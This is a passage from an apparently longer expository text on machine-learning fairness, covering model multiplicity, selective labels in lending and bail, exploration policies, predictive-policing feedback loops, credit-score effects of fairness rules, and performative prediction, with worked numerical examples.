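On the COMPAS data, self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half the defendants, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about each of them. For nearly a quarter of defendants, it was about 0.5. The results were almost identical across racial groups. In the census data on incomes, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less stable for men than for women.

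This instability also affects research on fairness. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models trained on the same data could have very different error rates for each group. When they averaged over many models, most of the gaps between groups were small. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the false positive rates were 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white ones. A researcher who tests only a few models may report a gap that is mostly due to chance and credit a correction method with removing it. Cooper and colleagues recommend revisiting all earlier experiments of this kind. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes similar evidence from Ganesh and co-authors, who traced large variation in group fairness measures to randomness in training.

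Cooper and colleagues trained their own models on the COMPAS data, so their results do not undermine ProPublica's counts of the actual tool's errors. An average over many models can also hide a real problem, because a court or lender normally uses only one. If that model has a 10-point gap by chance, the gap still affects the people it scores.

To reduce arbitrariness, Cooper and colleagues combined the models' predictions by vote and made no prediction if self-consistency was below 0.75. This usually improved accuracy among the people who received a prediction, but the simplest version would have left out almost half of the COMPAS defendants. Somebody still has to decide the cases left out, which are harder to predict. In the census data, the models' error rate for these people was close to 40%, compared with 17% for everyone under a single model.

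### Evidence from prisons and college admissions

Models' predictions differ less in other data. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied prisons in Catalonia, which have since 2009 used a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The models gave different weights to the same features, but all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. Two models chosen at random made the same prediction for a given person 91% of the time.

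Models with similar accuracy do not necessarily agree about individuals. If 78 models each misclassified 30% of people but erred on different people, two of them might agree only 57% of the time. In Catalonia, the models mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed about people close to the cut-off. These figures are not directly comparable with those from COMPAS, because Singh and Castillo did not resample the training data. They also required every model to treat signs of rehabilitation as lowering risk, which limited how much the models could differ.

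A human decision-maker may also ignore an arbitrary score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They trained one model on a single year of past admissions and another on two years. The models were similarly accurate, but when the researchers divided the scores into ten bands, the two models placed 73.2% of applicants in different bands. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

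Where the scores differed, showing admissions officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a rise of 1.1 points, which the experiment does not rule out, would still matter. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. By contrast, if a lender refuses everyone who scores below 0.8, all of the arbitrariness in its scores carries over into its decisions.

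### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

Arbitrary refusals may seem unfair to the people refused even when they affect every group equally. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* distinguishes harm to protected groups from other unfair differentiation, but adds that the two overlap because incorrect decisions may affect minorities more often. Cooper and colleagues think arbitrary classification is intuitively unfair and threatens the legitimacy of automated decisions.

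The complaint is partly about the reasons for the decision. If a lender rejects an applicant because she scored 0.79 and needed 0.80, but an equally accurate model would have given her 0.81, her score does not show that she is a worse risk than the people who got loans. The lender has to draw the line somewhere, and it would gain or lose almost nothing by lending to someone whose true probability of repaying is close to 0.8. Fair lotteries also give different results to people with equal claims, often without wronging the losers.

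A model chosen by chance differs from a fair lottery because its result can affect a person in many decisions. The hiring vendor described earlier scored applicants for 156 employers. If such a vendor uses one model for many similar jobs, an applicant with an unlucky score may be rejected for all of them, while separate draws would have given her several chances. However, Singh and Castillo note that people often dislike decisions made at random.

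Past exclusion may cause some of the uncertainty about a person. Lee and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty should not count against a member of a minority, especially if it stems from a history of discrimination. In Phelps's model, however, an employer that ignored the extra noise in its information about foreign applicants would accept some whose expected ability was below its threshold. Someone has to bear the consequences of missing information, and the person it concerns is seldom the one who could most easily have collected more.

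*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research by Long and co-authors which found that group fairness requirements (rules that equalise statistics across groups) can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary. For example, a rule that a lender must accept 60% of each group does not determine which people it accepts.

The case against arbitrary decisions is strongest where the harm is serious and the decision-maker could easily avoid it. Singh and Castillo propose that prisons give each person the lowest risk score produced by any of the similarly accurate models, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In their test, this policy wrongly predicted reoffending for 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% under single models of the same basic type. It also failed to identify 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%.

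A lender has less reason to approve applicants whenever their scores are uncertain. Lending to an applicant whose scores range from 0.74 to 0.82 and average 0.78 would lose it 0.1 units on average. But the lender could use the average of many models instead of one model's score. It would still refuse this applicant, but the refusal would depend much less on which past borrowers happened to be in the sample.

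## Learning only from the people who were accepted

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it accepts her. Similarly, an employer never sees the work of candidates it rejected, and a court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named this difficulty. Selective labels are outcomes that are known only for people who received a particular decision, so the evidence for judging a new system comes from the decisions it is meant to improve.

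Whose outcomes are recorded can depend on more than the decision-maker's choice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that in bail cases a judge often sets a sum of money, and a defendant who cannot raise it may stay in jail. Whether the records contain an outcome then depends on the defendant's savings as well as the judge's view of the risk. Lenders also have no repayment records for applicants who turn down the terms they are offered.

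### What the records leave open

Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 90% of them, or 540, repay. If all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the true repayment rate of the 1,000 is 54%. If all 400 would have repaid, it is 94%. The records are compatible with any rate in between. For an acceptance rate a and a repayment rate r among the accepted,

a × r ≤ true repayment rate ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

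The range is always as wide as the share of people refused, so it would stay at 40 percentage points even with a million more applicants handled in the same way.

The error rates are no more certain. The false negative rate could be anywhere from 0 to 43%, because the refused applicants may include no repayers or as many as 400 out of a total of 940. The false positive rate could be anywhere from 13% to 100%.

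The range is also wider for the group that the lender refuses more often. In the earlier example, the lender accepted 600 people from group A, of whom 560 repaid, and 200 from group B, of whom 180 repaid. From its records, the lender could tell only that the base rate was between 56% and 96% for group A and between 18% and 98% for group B. The true rates were 80% and 60%, but the lender could not rule out that group B repays more often.

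Narrowing the range requires an assumption. If the lender assumes that refused applicants repay no more often than accepted ones, the upper limit for all 1,000 applicants falls from 94% to 90%. A stronger and very common assumption is that accepted and refused people with the same recorded features behave alike. This assumption fails when the people who made the decisions knew something that isn't in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) examines this problem.

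In a simple example, 200 loan applicants have identical files, and 140 of them would repay. Loan officers interview them all and accept the 100 who make the better impression. Of these, 85 repay, while only 55 of the rejected applicants would have. A model trained on the records of the accepted loans gives every such file a score of 0.85. If the lender then replaces its officers with the model, it accepts all 200 applicants and loses an average of half a unit per loan, whereas it earned a quarter of a unit per loan with the officers.

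### What lenient decision-makers reveal

Some of the missing outcomes can be recovered if decision-makers differ in how strict they are and cases are assigned to them at random. Suppose a strict loan officer accepts 60% of her applicants, of whom 90% repay, while a lenient colleague accepts 90%, of whom 80% repay. Of every 100 people who apply to the lenient officer, 72 are known to repay and 10 are rejected, so between 72% and 82% of all her applicants would repay. Random assignment gives both officers the same mix of people, so this range also holds for the strict officer's applicants, and it is narrower than the range her own records would give. If the lenient officer also accepts everyone the strict officer would, the 30 extra people she accepts in every 100 include 18 repayers, so applicants near the strict officer's cut-off repay about 60% of the time.

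Lakkaraju and co-authors used such differences to compare an algorithm with judges, in a method called contraction. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss their court date. A stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 80, and 15 of them miss it. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known because they were released, and uses the algorithm to remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 6 of those 10 missed their date, the remaining 80 include only 12 who did, so the algorithm does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

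*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and shows when random assignment is enough to identify the missing outcomes. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) credits Ben-Michael and co-authors with giving such heuristics a firmer statistical basis.

The best-known application to bail is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). In one policy simulation, releasing defendants according to an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

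Contraction alone could not produce the 41.9% figure, because it can test only the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judge did. Jailing fewer means releasing defendants whom judges held, so researchers must estimate how those defendants would have behaved by looking at similar ones who went free. If judges saw warning signs that the files omit, the estimate is too optimistic. Kleinberg and co-authors tested for this and still found large gains, but their figures are best read as upper limits.

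Lenient decision-makers provide no data on people whom everyone refuses. The standard statistical correction, which gives more weight to accepted people who resemble the refused, can't fill this gap. If a lender accepted one in ten applicants of some type, it can count each accepted applicant's outcome ten times, but if it accepted none, it has no outcomes to count. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova make this point in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), with the example of offenders who are ineligible for bail. They propose treating a case that experts consistently reject as if its outcome were known to be bad. This is reasonable when the experts are right for good reasons, but if they share a prejudice, the method adds that prejudice to the training data.

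### Fairness measured on the accepted

Missing outcomes can also defeat an attempt to make a system fair. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people who would repay a loan, 500 with strong files and 500 with modest ones. In the past, the lender accepted all 1,000 from the favoured group. From the other group, it accepted the 500 with strong files but only 100 with modest ones. A new model accepts only people with strong files, so it wrongly refuses half of the repayers in each group and treats the groups equally by this measure.

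The records, however, contain only 600 repayers from the disfavoured group. The model refuses 100 of them, so its false negative rate appears to be 17% for that group, compared with 50% for the favoured group. A developer who wants equal rates might therefore have the model also refuse 200 applicants from the disfavoured group who have strong files. Both rates would then be 50% in the records, but the true rate for the disfavoured group would have risen to 70%.

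In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) proved that, under fairly general conditions, some unfairness can remain after the correction, and that it falls on the same group as the original prejudice. They illustrated this with New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which the police recorded whether someone carried a weapon only if they stopped that person. Their remedy is to reweight the records to match the whole population, which requires separate data on who is in it.

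*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a lender checks for equality of opportunity using only its own borrowers. Equality of opportunity, the half of equalised odds that concerns false negatives, requires the lender to accept the same share of the people who would repay in each group. Everyone in the lender's data was accepted, so the acceptance rate is 100% in each group and the measured gap is always zero, however many good applicants the lender turns away.

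An obvious alternative is to fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out what this does to the estimated gap in repayment rates:

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀)

The error in a group's estimated repayment rate is r × e, where r is the share of the group that the lender refuses and e is the model's average error on those refused people. The same prediction error therefore distorts the estimate more for a group with more refusals. Suppose the lender refuses 40% of group A and 80% of group B, and the model overstates repayment by 10 points among the refused in both. This adds 4 points to group A's rate and 8 to group B's, so if group A's true rate is 20 points higher, the estimated gap is only 16. A lender can reduce this error by improving its predictions for refused people, which requires accepting some of them, or by refusing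 fewer people in the group it predicts badly.

But an auditor can sometimes reach a firm conclusion without filling in missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study whether an existing rule could be on the accuracy-fairness frontier when some outcomes are missing. A rule is on this frontier if no other rule can improve one group's accuracy, the other group's accuracy or fairness without making another of the three worse.

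Their method assumes that each missing outcome is the one that would make the existing rule's decision correct. Suppose the rule refuses a certain type of applicant, and that of 100 such people, earlier loan officers accepted 90, of whom 60 repaid and 30 defaulted. The method assumes that the other 10 would have defaulted. Refusing all 100 would then be wrong for 60 people and accepting them all would be wrong for 40, so accepting makes fewer errors whatever the 10 would have done. If the officers had instead accepted only 60, of whom 40 repaid and 20 defaulted, the method would assume 40 more defaults. Refusal would then be wrong for 40 people and acceptance for 60, so we could not tell from the data which makes fewer errors.

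If an alternative beats the existing rule even on these terms, Liu and colleagues can construct a single rule that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This matters in law because a US employer can lose a disparate-impact case if a less discriminatory practice would have served it as well. However, the result counts both kinds of error equally, although a default costs the lender in this example four times what a repaid loan earns, and it measures fairness by acceptance rates. It also requires some recorded repayments and some recorded defaults for every type of applicant, which again excludes people whom nobody ever accepted. If selection depended only on recorded features, the frontier could be estimated exactly. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

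### Accepting people in order to learn

The direct way to find out about refused applicants is to accept some of them. A lender that explores has to decide whom to accept, and a simple rule adds a margin for uncertainty to each score:

accept if estimate + margin of error > threshold

Two applicants in an earlier example both scored 0.78, with plausible ranges of 0.76 to 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.96, so their margins are 0.02 and 0.18. With a threshold of 0.8, the lender refuses the applicant it knows a lot about and accepts the other, whose true probability might be well above the threshold.

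The margin shrinks as outcomes arrive, so the rule corrects itself. Suppose the lender has records of 25 borrowers in some occupation, of whom 18 repaid, and that the true rate is 75%. With the usual 95% margin, it might go through these stages:

| Borrowers so far | Repaid | Estimate | Margin | Sum | Next applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 72% | 18 points | 90% | Accept |
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 8 points | 83% | Accept |
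| 400 | 300 | 75% | 4 points | 79% | Refuse |

The lender has made 375 more loans, of which 282 were repaid and 93 were not. It has lost 90 units to learn that its first impression was right. A lender that looked only at the estimate would have stopped lending at 72% and lost nothing. But it would also have stopped if the true rate had been 86%, like the paramedics'. Each loan would then have earned 0.3 units on average, or 300 units over the next 1,000 applicants. If those are the only two possibilities, exploring is profitable in expectation when the chance of the better one is above about 23%.

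*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus et al., 2020) shows why a lender can't rely on retraining alone. If the lender applies a strict cut-off and learns only from the people it accepts, it can go on using a poor rule indefinitely, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. The paper proposes giving everyone some chance of acceptance. One version accepts all applicants the current model predicts will be profitable, and a random selection of the rest. In experiments on artificial data and the COMPAS records, the randomised policies did better on both profit and fairness than policies built on prediction alone. However, Lee and colleagues note that in one case the randomised policies did not overtake the fixed one until the 50th round.

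*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) compared ways of choosing whom to interview, using records of applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. A standard algorithm picked candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters had chosen, but it picked far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. An algorithm that gave extra credit for uncertainty, as the rule above does, also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate while selecting a more diverse group. The company had no hiring outcomes for applicants it had not interviewed, so part of the comparison relies on estimates. The study also measured success by whether candidates were hired, which reflects interviewers' opinions rather than later job performance.

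Biased outcomes make exploration more expensive. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, consider a decision-maker who sees only a distorted evaluation of each choice:

evaluation = true value ± group bias + noise

The bias raises one group's evaluations and lowers the other's. Rankings within a group are still right, but comparing the best candidates from each group requires an estimate of the bias. Suppose the leading candidates from one group all have long experience and those from the other have little. A gap in their evaluations could come from experience or from prejudice, and an employer must also try people it already knows to be weaker to separate the two. In the worst case, the total loss grows with the number of decisions T roughly as T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) when evaluations are fair. Ignoring constants,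 this makes the loss ten times larger over a million decisions. If one group clearly contains all of the best candidates, the bias adds little to the loss.

### Five lending methods in simulation

Lee and colleagues tested exploration on 20,000 simulated loan applicants, because only a simulation can reveal what refused people would have done. The lender starts with one quarter in which it knows every outcome. In each later quarter it chooses whom to accept within a budget, sees whether they repay and updates a logistic regression. The researchers could distort the data in several ways, for example by making recorded repayment look worse for the minority or by replacing income with a proxy that understates it for one group. They compared five methods:

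- No exploration: the lender accepts the applicants with the best scores.
- Random exploration: it also accepts some people at random from an uncertain middle range.
- Weighted exploration: it favours people in that range who have higher scores.
- Uncertainty-aware exploration: it picks at random among people whose 95% confidence interval includes the threshold.
- Counterfactual utility: it does not explore, but trains the model on the estimated profit from refused applicants as well as the actual profit from accepted ones.

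When the labels were biased, counterfactual utility did best on most measures of fairness and brought the groups' acceptance rates close together. It ranked last when a biased proxy replaced income, and the gap in acceptance rates widened from quarter to quarter. It used the same distorted incomes to estimate what refused people would have earned the lender, so each update built on the error. Every method left a substantial gap under a further distortion, in which the proxy's meaning depended on group membership.

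The paper reports conflicting results on how counterfactual utility affects profit. In the main text, it reduces profit little or not at all, and even increases it when label bias is strong. In the appendix, which compares the methods under more conditions, it is consistently the least profitable. Weighted exploration ranked first for profit in nearly every condition, ahead of not exploring. The differences in the main text are small, which may explain some of the conflict.

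The way the method trains its model may also affect the results. For each refused applicant, the training formula adds the profit that the model itself predicts from lending to that person. Training can therefore increase the total by making the model predict that refused applicants would repay, and there are no recorded outcomes to check those predictions against. Overly optimistic predictions would offset labels that are too harsh on a minority, but they would not reliably improve the lender's profit. The exploring methods avoid this problem because they test their predictions on real borrowers.

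Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lending in which a default again costs four times what a repaid loan earns, and borrowers' credit scores rise or fall with their repayments. Each lender started with 1,000 units. A method that sought only profit ended with about 1,625 units on average, but among people who would repay, the groups' chances of acceptance differed by 38 percentage points. Three methods designed for long-term fairness or similar constraints had gaps of 30 to 41 points, because they measured fairness only on accepted people. The researchers' own method, which fills in missing outcomes and rewards the lender for accepting a wider range of people, cut the gap to 5 points or less. It ended with about 1,246 units on average, a gain roughly 60% smaller than that of the profit-only method.

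That is a large drop, but most of it seems to come from the fairness requirement rather than the missing outcomes. A comparison method with access to every applicant's true outcome reached a similar gap and averaged only 1,157 units. In a simulation of school admissions, no method brought the gap below the target of 5 points.

### Objections to exploration

Randomness is hard to defend to the person it affects. Two applicants with identical files may get different answers, which violates individual fairness, and Lee and colleagues warn that a system could even refuse someone who is predicted to repay. The version from Kilbertus and co-authors avoids such refusals by accepting everyone above the threshold and using chance only to give loans to people who would otherwise have been refused. Research that Lee and colleagues cite suggests that people's acceptance of a random procedure depends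 partly on how familiar it is. The rule with a margin of error involves no lottery. It does treat people differently according to how much the lender knows about them, but so does a cautious lender that turns away anyone with a thin file.

When a lender makes exploratory loans, the borrowers who default bear some of the losses. If it makes 1,000 such loans to people who score 0.70, about 300 will default and damage their credit records. The other 700 get a loan they would have been refused, and later applicants like them may benefit too, but this does not compensate the 300. The lender could make these loans small, although repaying a small loan is weaker evidence that someone can repay a large one. It could also bear more of the loss by not pursuing the debt.

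In criminal justice, exploration can harm third parties. A court that released high-risk defendants to see what happened would be experimenting on their possible victims. Kilbertus and co-authors accept that society may not tolerate every exploring policy. Bail researchers need such experiments less, because judges already differ in leniency and courts assign cases to them more or less at random.

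The legal position is unsettled. Lee and colleagues argue that exploration may be riskier under discrimination law than ordinary prediction, because treating similar people inconsistently can create liability even if the policy later benefits the group as a whole. But they also argue that giving weight to uncertainty differs from affirmative action, because it favours people the lender knows little about, whatever their group. This defence is strongest if the lender calculates the margin from each person's file, because setting a wider margin for everyone in a protected group would be disparate treatment.

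Exploration also takes time, so a lender that makes few decisions or stops early may cause the harm of exploring without ever reaching the better policy. But never exploring also causes harm. Of every 1,000 people the lender refuses at a score of 0.70, about 700 would have repaid, and the lender will never learn this from its records.

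## Decisions that change the data and the people

A lender's refusals leave gaps in its records, but decisions can also change the data collected later and the people being judged. Police, for example, log crime mainly where they patrol, which distorts their records. A borrower given a loan she cannot repay ends up poorer and a worse risk next time. Better record-keeping can correct the distorted records, but it does not help a borrower whom an earlier decision harmed.

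### Five feedback loops

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's decisions alter the data or people it later judges. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguished five kinds and then checked their list against 27 papers. All five can occur in lending:

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Bias it can affect |
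|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Only accepted applicants have repayment records | Representation |
| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | Measurement |
| Outcome | What happens in the case itself | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |
| Individual | The person's actual qualities | A loan pays for training that leads to a better job | Historical |
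| Sampling | Who comes forward | People in a group with many refusals stop applying | Representation |

Representation bias means that the data under-represent part of the population. The model and feature loops change what the lender records, while the individual and sampling loops change the people it judges. The outcome loop partly changes both. When a borrower defaults partly because of the price of her loan, the default is real, but the record makes her look like a bad risk.

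People may also deliberately change their behavior in response to a rule. An applicant who pays off her debts becomes a better risk, but one who opens extra credit lines to raise her score may not. Pagan and colleagues call such responses adversarial, though they do not mean that the applicant is malicious.

A feedback loop can reduce bias as well as increase it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends items to 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, the site's data at first understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accurate new data on users' clicks gradually replaced the old data, and the bias disappeared. New data could correct a lender's records in a similar way, but mainly for people who get loans.

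In another version of the simulation, users who received no recommendation left the site, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The second group shrank from 504 users to 89. In a version where a recommendation itself made a click more likely, a model that started out unbiased ended up overstating one group's interest by about 0.2 and understating the other's by about as much. The researchers chose these conditions to illustrate each loop, so the results show what can happen but not how often it does.

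### Patrols that confirm themselves

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past records show 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Every day the police patrol the district with more recorded incidents and log 5 more there. After ten days the records stand at 110 and 40, and the first district's share has risen from 60% to 73%. After 100 days it is 93%. Every incident in the log happened, but the police never visit the second district, so they never find out that it has as much crime as the first.

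Sending patrols to both districts in proportion to their records would slow this down but not correct it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses that policy as repeated draws from an urn. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows the district. The police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

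If the districts have equal crime, the first district's share of the balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at 50%. The final share depends on the starting numbers and on chance. With 60 and 40 balls at the start, it will probably be between 50% and 70%. With 3 and 2, it could easily be anywhere from 20% to 90%.

A small difference in crime produces a much larger error. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of records in the two districts, and c₁ and c₂ the chances that a patrol finds a crime there. The chance that the next record comes from the second district is

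n₂c₂ / (n₁c₁ + n₂c₂)

Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first district and an 11% chance in the second. If each district has half of the records, the second has a 52% chance of supplying the next one, which matches its share of the crime. That chance rises to 62% when the second district has 60% of the records, and to 91% when it has 90%. The chance is always higher than the district's current share of the records, so the share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that the second district eventually receives all of the patrols.

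Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they do not depend on where the police go. Suppose patrols have a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 20% in the other, residents report crime at those same rates, and both sources count equally. By the paper's formula, the second district ends up with 73% of the patrols but has 67% of the crime. This assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report a crime, which may not be true.

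### Correcting for the number of visits

If the police spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, they will find about 90% of their incidents there even when crime is equal. To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each discovered incident with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. When crime is equal, the incidents kept from the heavily patrolled district make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of all those discovered, and the incidents kept from the other district make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Survey statisticians get the same effect by giving less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

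In the earlier example, the two districts start with 60 and 40 records. If the police choose where to go each day in proportion to the records they have kept, then with the correction each district gains about 1.2 records a day on average. After 100 days the totals are roughly 180 and 160, so the first district's share has fallen from 60% to 53%, and it continues to approach 50%.

The correction works only if the police sometimes go to the district with fewer records, just as lenders must sometimes approve applicants they would otherwise reject to learn whether they repay. If the police always went to the district with more records, they would discard every incident they found there and find none in the other district, so the records would stay at 60 and 40.

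The correction also does not adjust for what officers do when they arrive. In the earlier example, the police were twice as likely to make an arrest for an offence in Northside as in Southside. Equalising the number of visits would leave that difference in the records. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work if recorded crime does not follow true crime rates.

### The Oakland simulations

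PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software to US police departments, published its algorithm, so outsiders could test it. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied it to drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. For comparison, it used a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics to estimate where drug users lived.

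Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. In a simulation of where the algorithm would have sent extra police on each day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

This disparity came from the existing records, without a feedback loop. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of crimes found in a targeted place by 20%, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger gap between targeted places and the rest. The direction of this result is convincing, but its size depends on the assumed 20%.

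Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum answered them in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered a measure independent of the police. She also said that the loop does not depend on where drug users live, since targeted patrols would make even representative records unrepresentative. The first objection still limits what the study shows about PredPol's actual customers. According to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Oakland had not used the algorithm to predict drug crime.

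Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their correction. Based on estimated drug use, the first of the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents should have received 57% of the patrols, but in the urn model it received all of them. In 300 simulations of a year, the forecasts from PredPol's algorithm varied widely and did not settle on the right split. With the correction, the forecasts centred on roughly the right split but remained noisy.

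### Loans that change the borrower

Lending more to a disadvantaged group seems likely to help it, but borrowers who default end up worse off. Liu and colleagues modelled this with a credit score on the usual US scale of 300 to 850. In their main illustration, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

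which is zero when p is two-thirds. The lender in the running example breaks even at 80%. A loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying therefore loses the lender half a unit on average but raises the borrower's credit score by 7.5 points. A loan to someone with a 50% chance hurts both, costing the lender 1.5 units and the borrower 37.5 points.

The effect on a whole group depends on how low a chance of repayment the lender will accept. Group B in the earlier example had 200 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, 100 with a 70% chance and 700 with a 50% chance. The table shows what happens under each rule when the lender maximises profit within it. Equality of opportunity equalises acceptance rates only among applicants who would repay.

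| Rule | Size of group A | Share of group B accepted | Average change in group B's credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Any | 20% | +10.5 |
| Demographic parity | Same as B | 30% | +11.3 |
| Demographic parity | 4 times B | 60% | 0 |
| Equality of opportunity | 4 times B | 37% | +8.6 |
| Equality of opportunity | 5 times B | 64% | −1.5 |

If the groups are the same size, the lender achieves demographic parity most cheaply by cutting group A's acceptance rate from 60% to 30% and raising group B's from 20% to 30%. Group B gains slightly. If group A is four times as large, cutting its loans would cost too much, so the lender accepts 60% of each group. Half of the loans in group B go to people with a 50% chance of repaying, whose losses cancel out the gains of the group's other borrowers.

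Liu and colleagues call a fall in a group's average score "active harm", and a worse result than profit-seeking alone would produce "relative harm". They proved that either fairness rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither rule is always better for the disadvantaged group. Over-lending is a particular danger when that group is small. If a lender seeking only profit would already accept a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other, equality of opportunity can make it accept fewer of the group's members.

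In this model, a lender that seeks only profit never causes active harm if its break-even point is higher than the borrowers'. A lender that loses four times as much from a default as it gains from a repayment meets this condition, because a default hurts a borrower only twice as much as a repayment helps. But such a lender can still give a group far fewer loans than would benefit that group.

The researchers then used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers making up 18% of the population and white borrowers 82%. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equality of opportunity and profit-seeking raised it by about the same amount. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it. At that ratio, a lender accepts only applicants with at least a 91% chance of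 repaying. This excludes many people whom a loan would help, so a fairness rule may do more good in this case.

If errors in the scores lead a lender to underestimate how often a disadvantaged group repays, it lends that group too little, so a rule that increases lending is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead directly maximize the group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, it would accept everyone in group B with at least a two-thirds chance of repaying, which would raise the group's average score by 11.3 points and reduce profit by 50 units across the 1,000 applicants.

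This study took the distribution of credit scores and the repayment rates from real records, but the researchers chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points themselves. They also modelled a single round of lending and assumed that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) extended the model but also had to assume how scores respond. They add that a lender's measured performance can improve because borrowers become less able to repay. For example, if refused applicants become less creditworthy, the refusals look correct.

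### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Economists worried about self-fulfilling forecasts long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an influential economic forecast would alter the economy it described, making accurate forecasting impossible. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered in the 1950s that at least one forecast can still come true after publication, as long as outcomes don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

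Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed set of data. Here the data depend on the model, so its performative risk is its average error on the data that result from using it:

performative risk of model θ = average error of θ on D(θ)

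where D(θ) stands for the people and outcomes that appear once model θ is in use. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it has itself produced, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. A lender has equal numbers of strong and weak applicants, who would repay at rates of 70% and 30% if everyone paid the same interest rate. It accepts them all but charges less to those it predicts will repay and more to the others, which affects whether they can:

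repayment rate = original rate + 0.2 × (prediction − 50%)

| Model | Prediction (strong / weak) | Actual repayment (strong / weak) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old records | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% / 17% | 77% / 23% | 0.183 |

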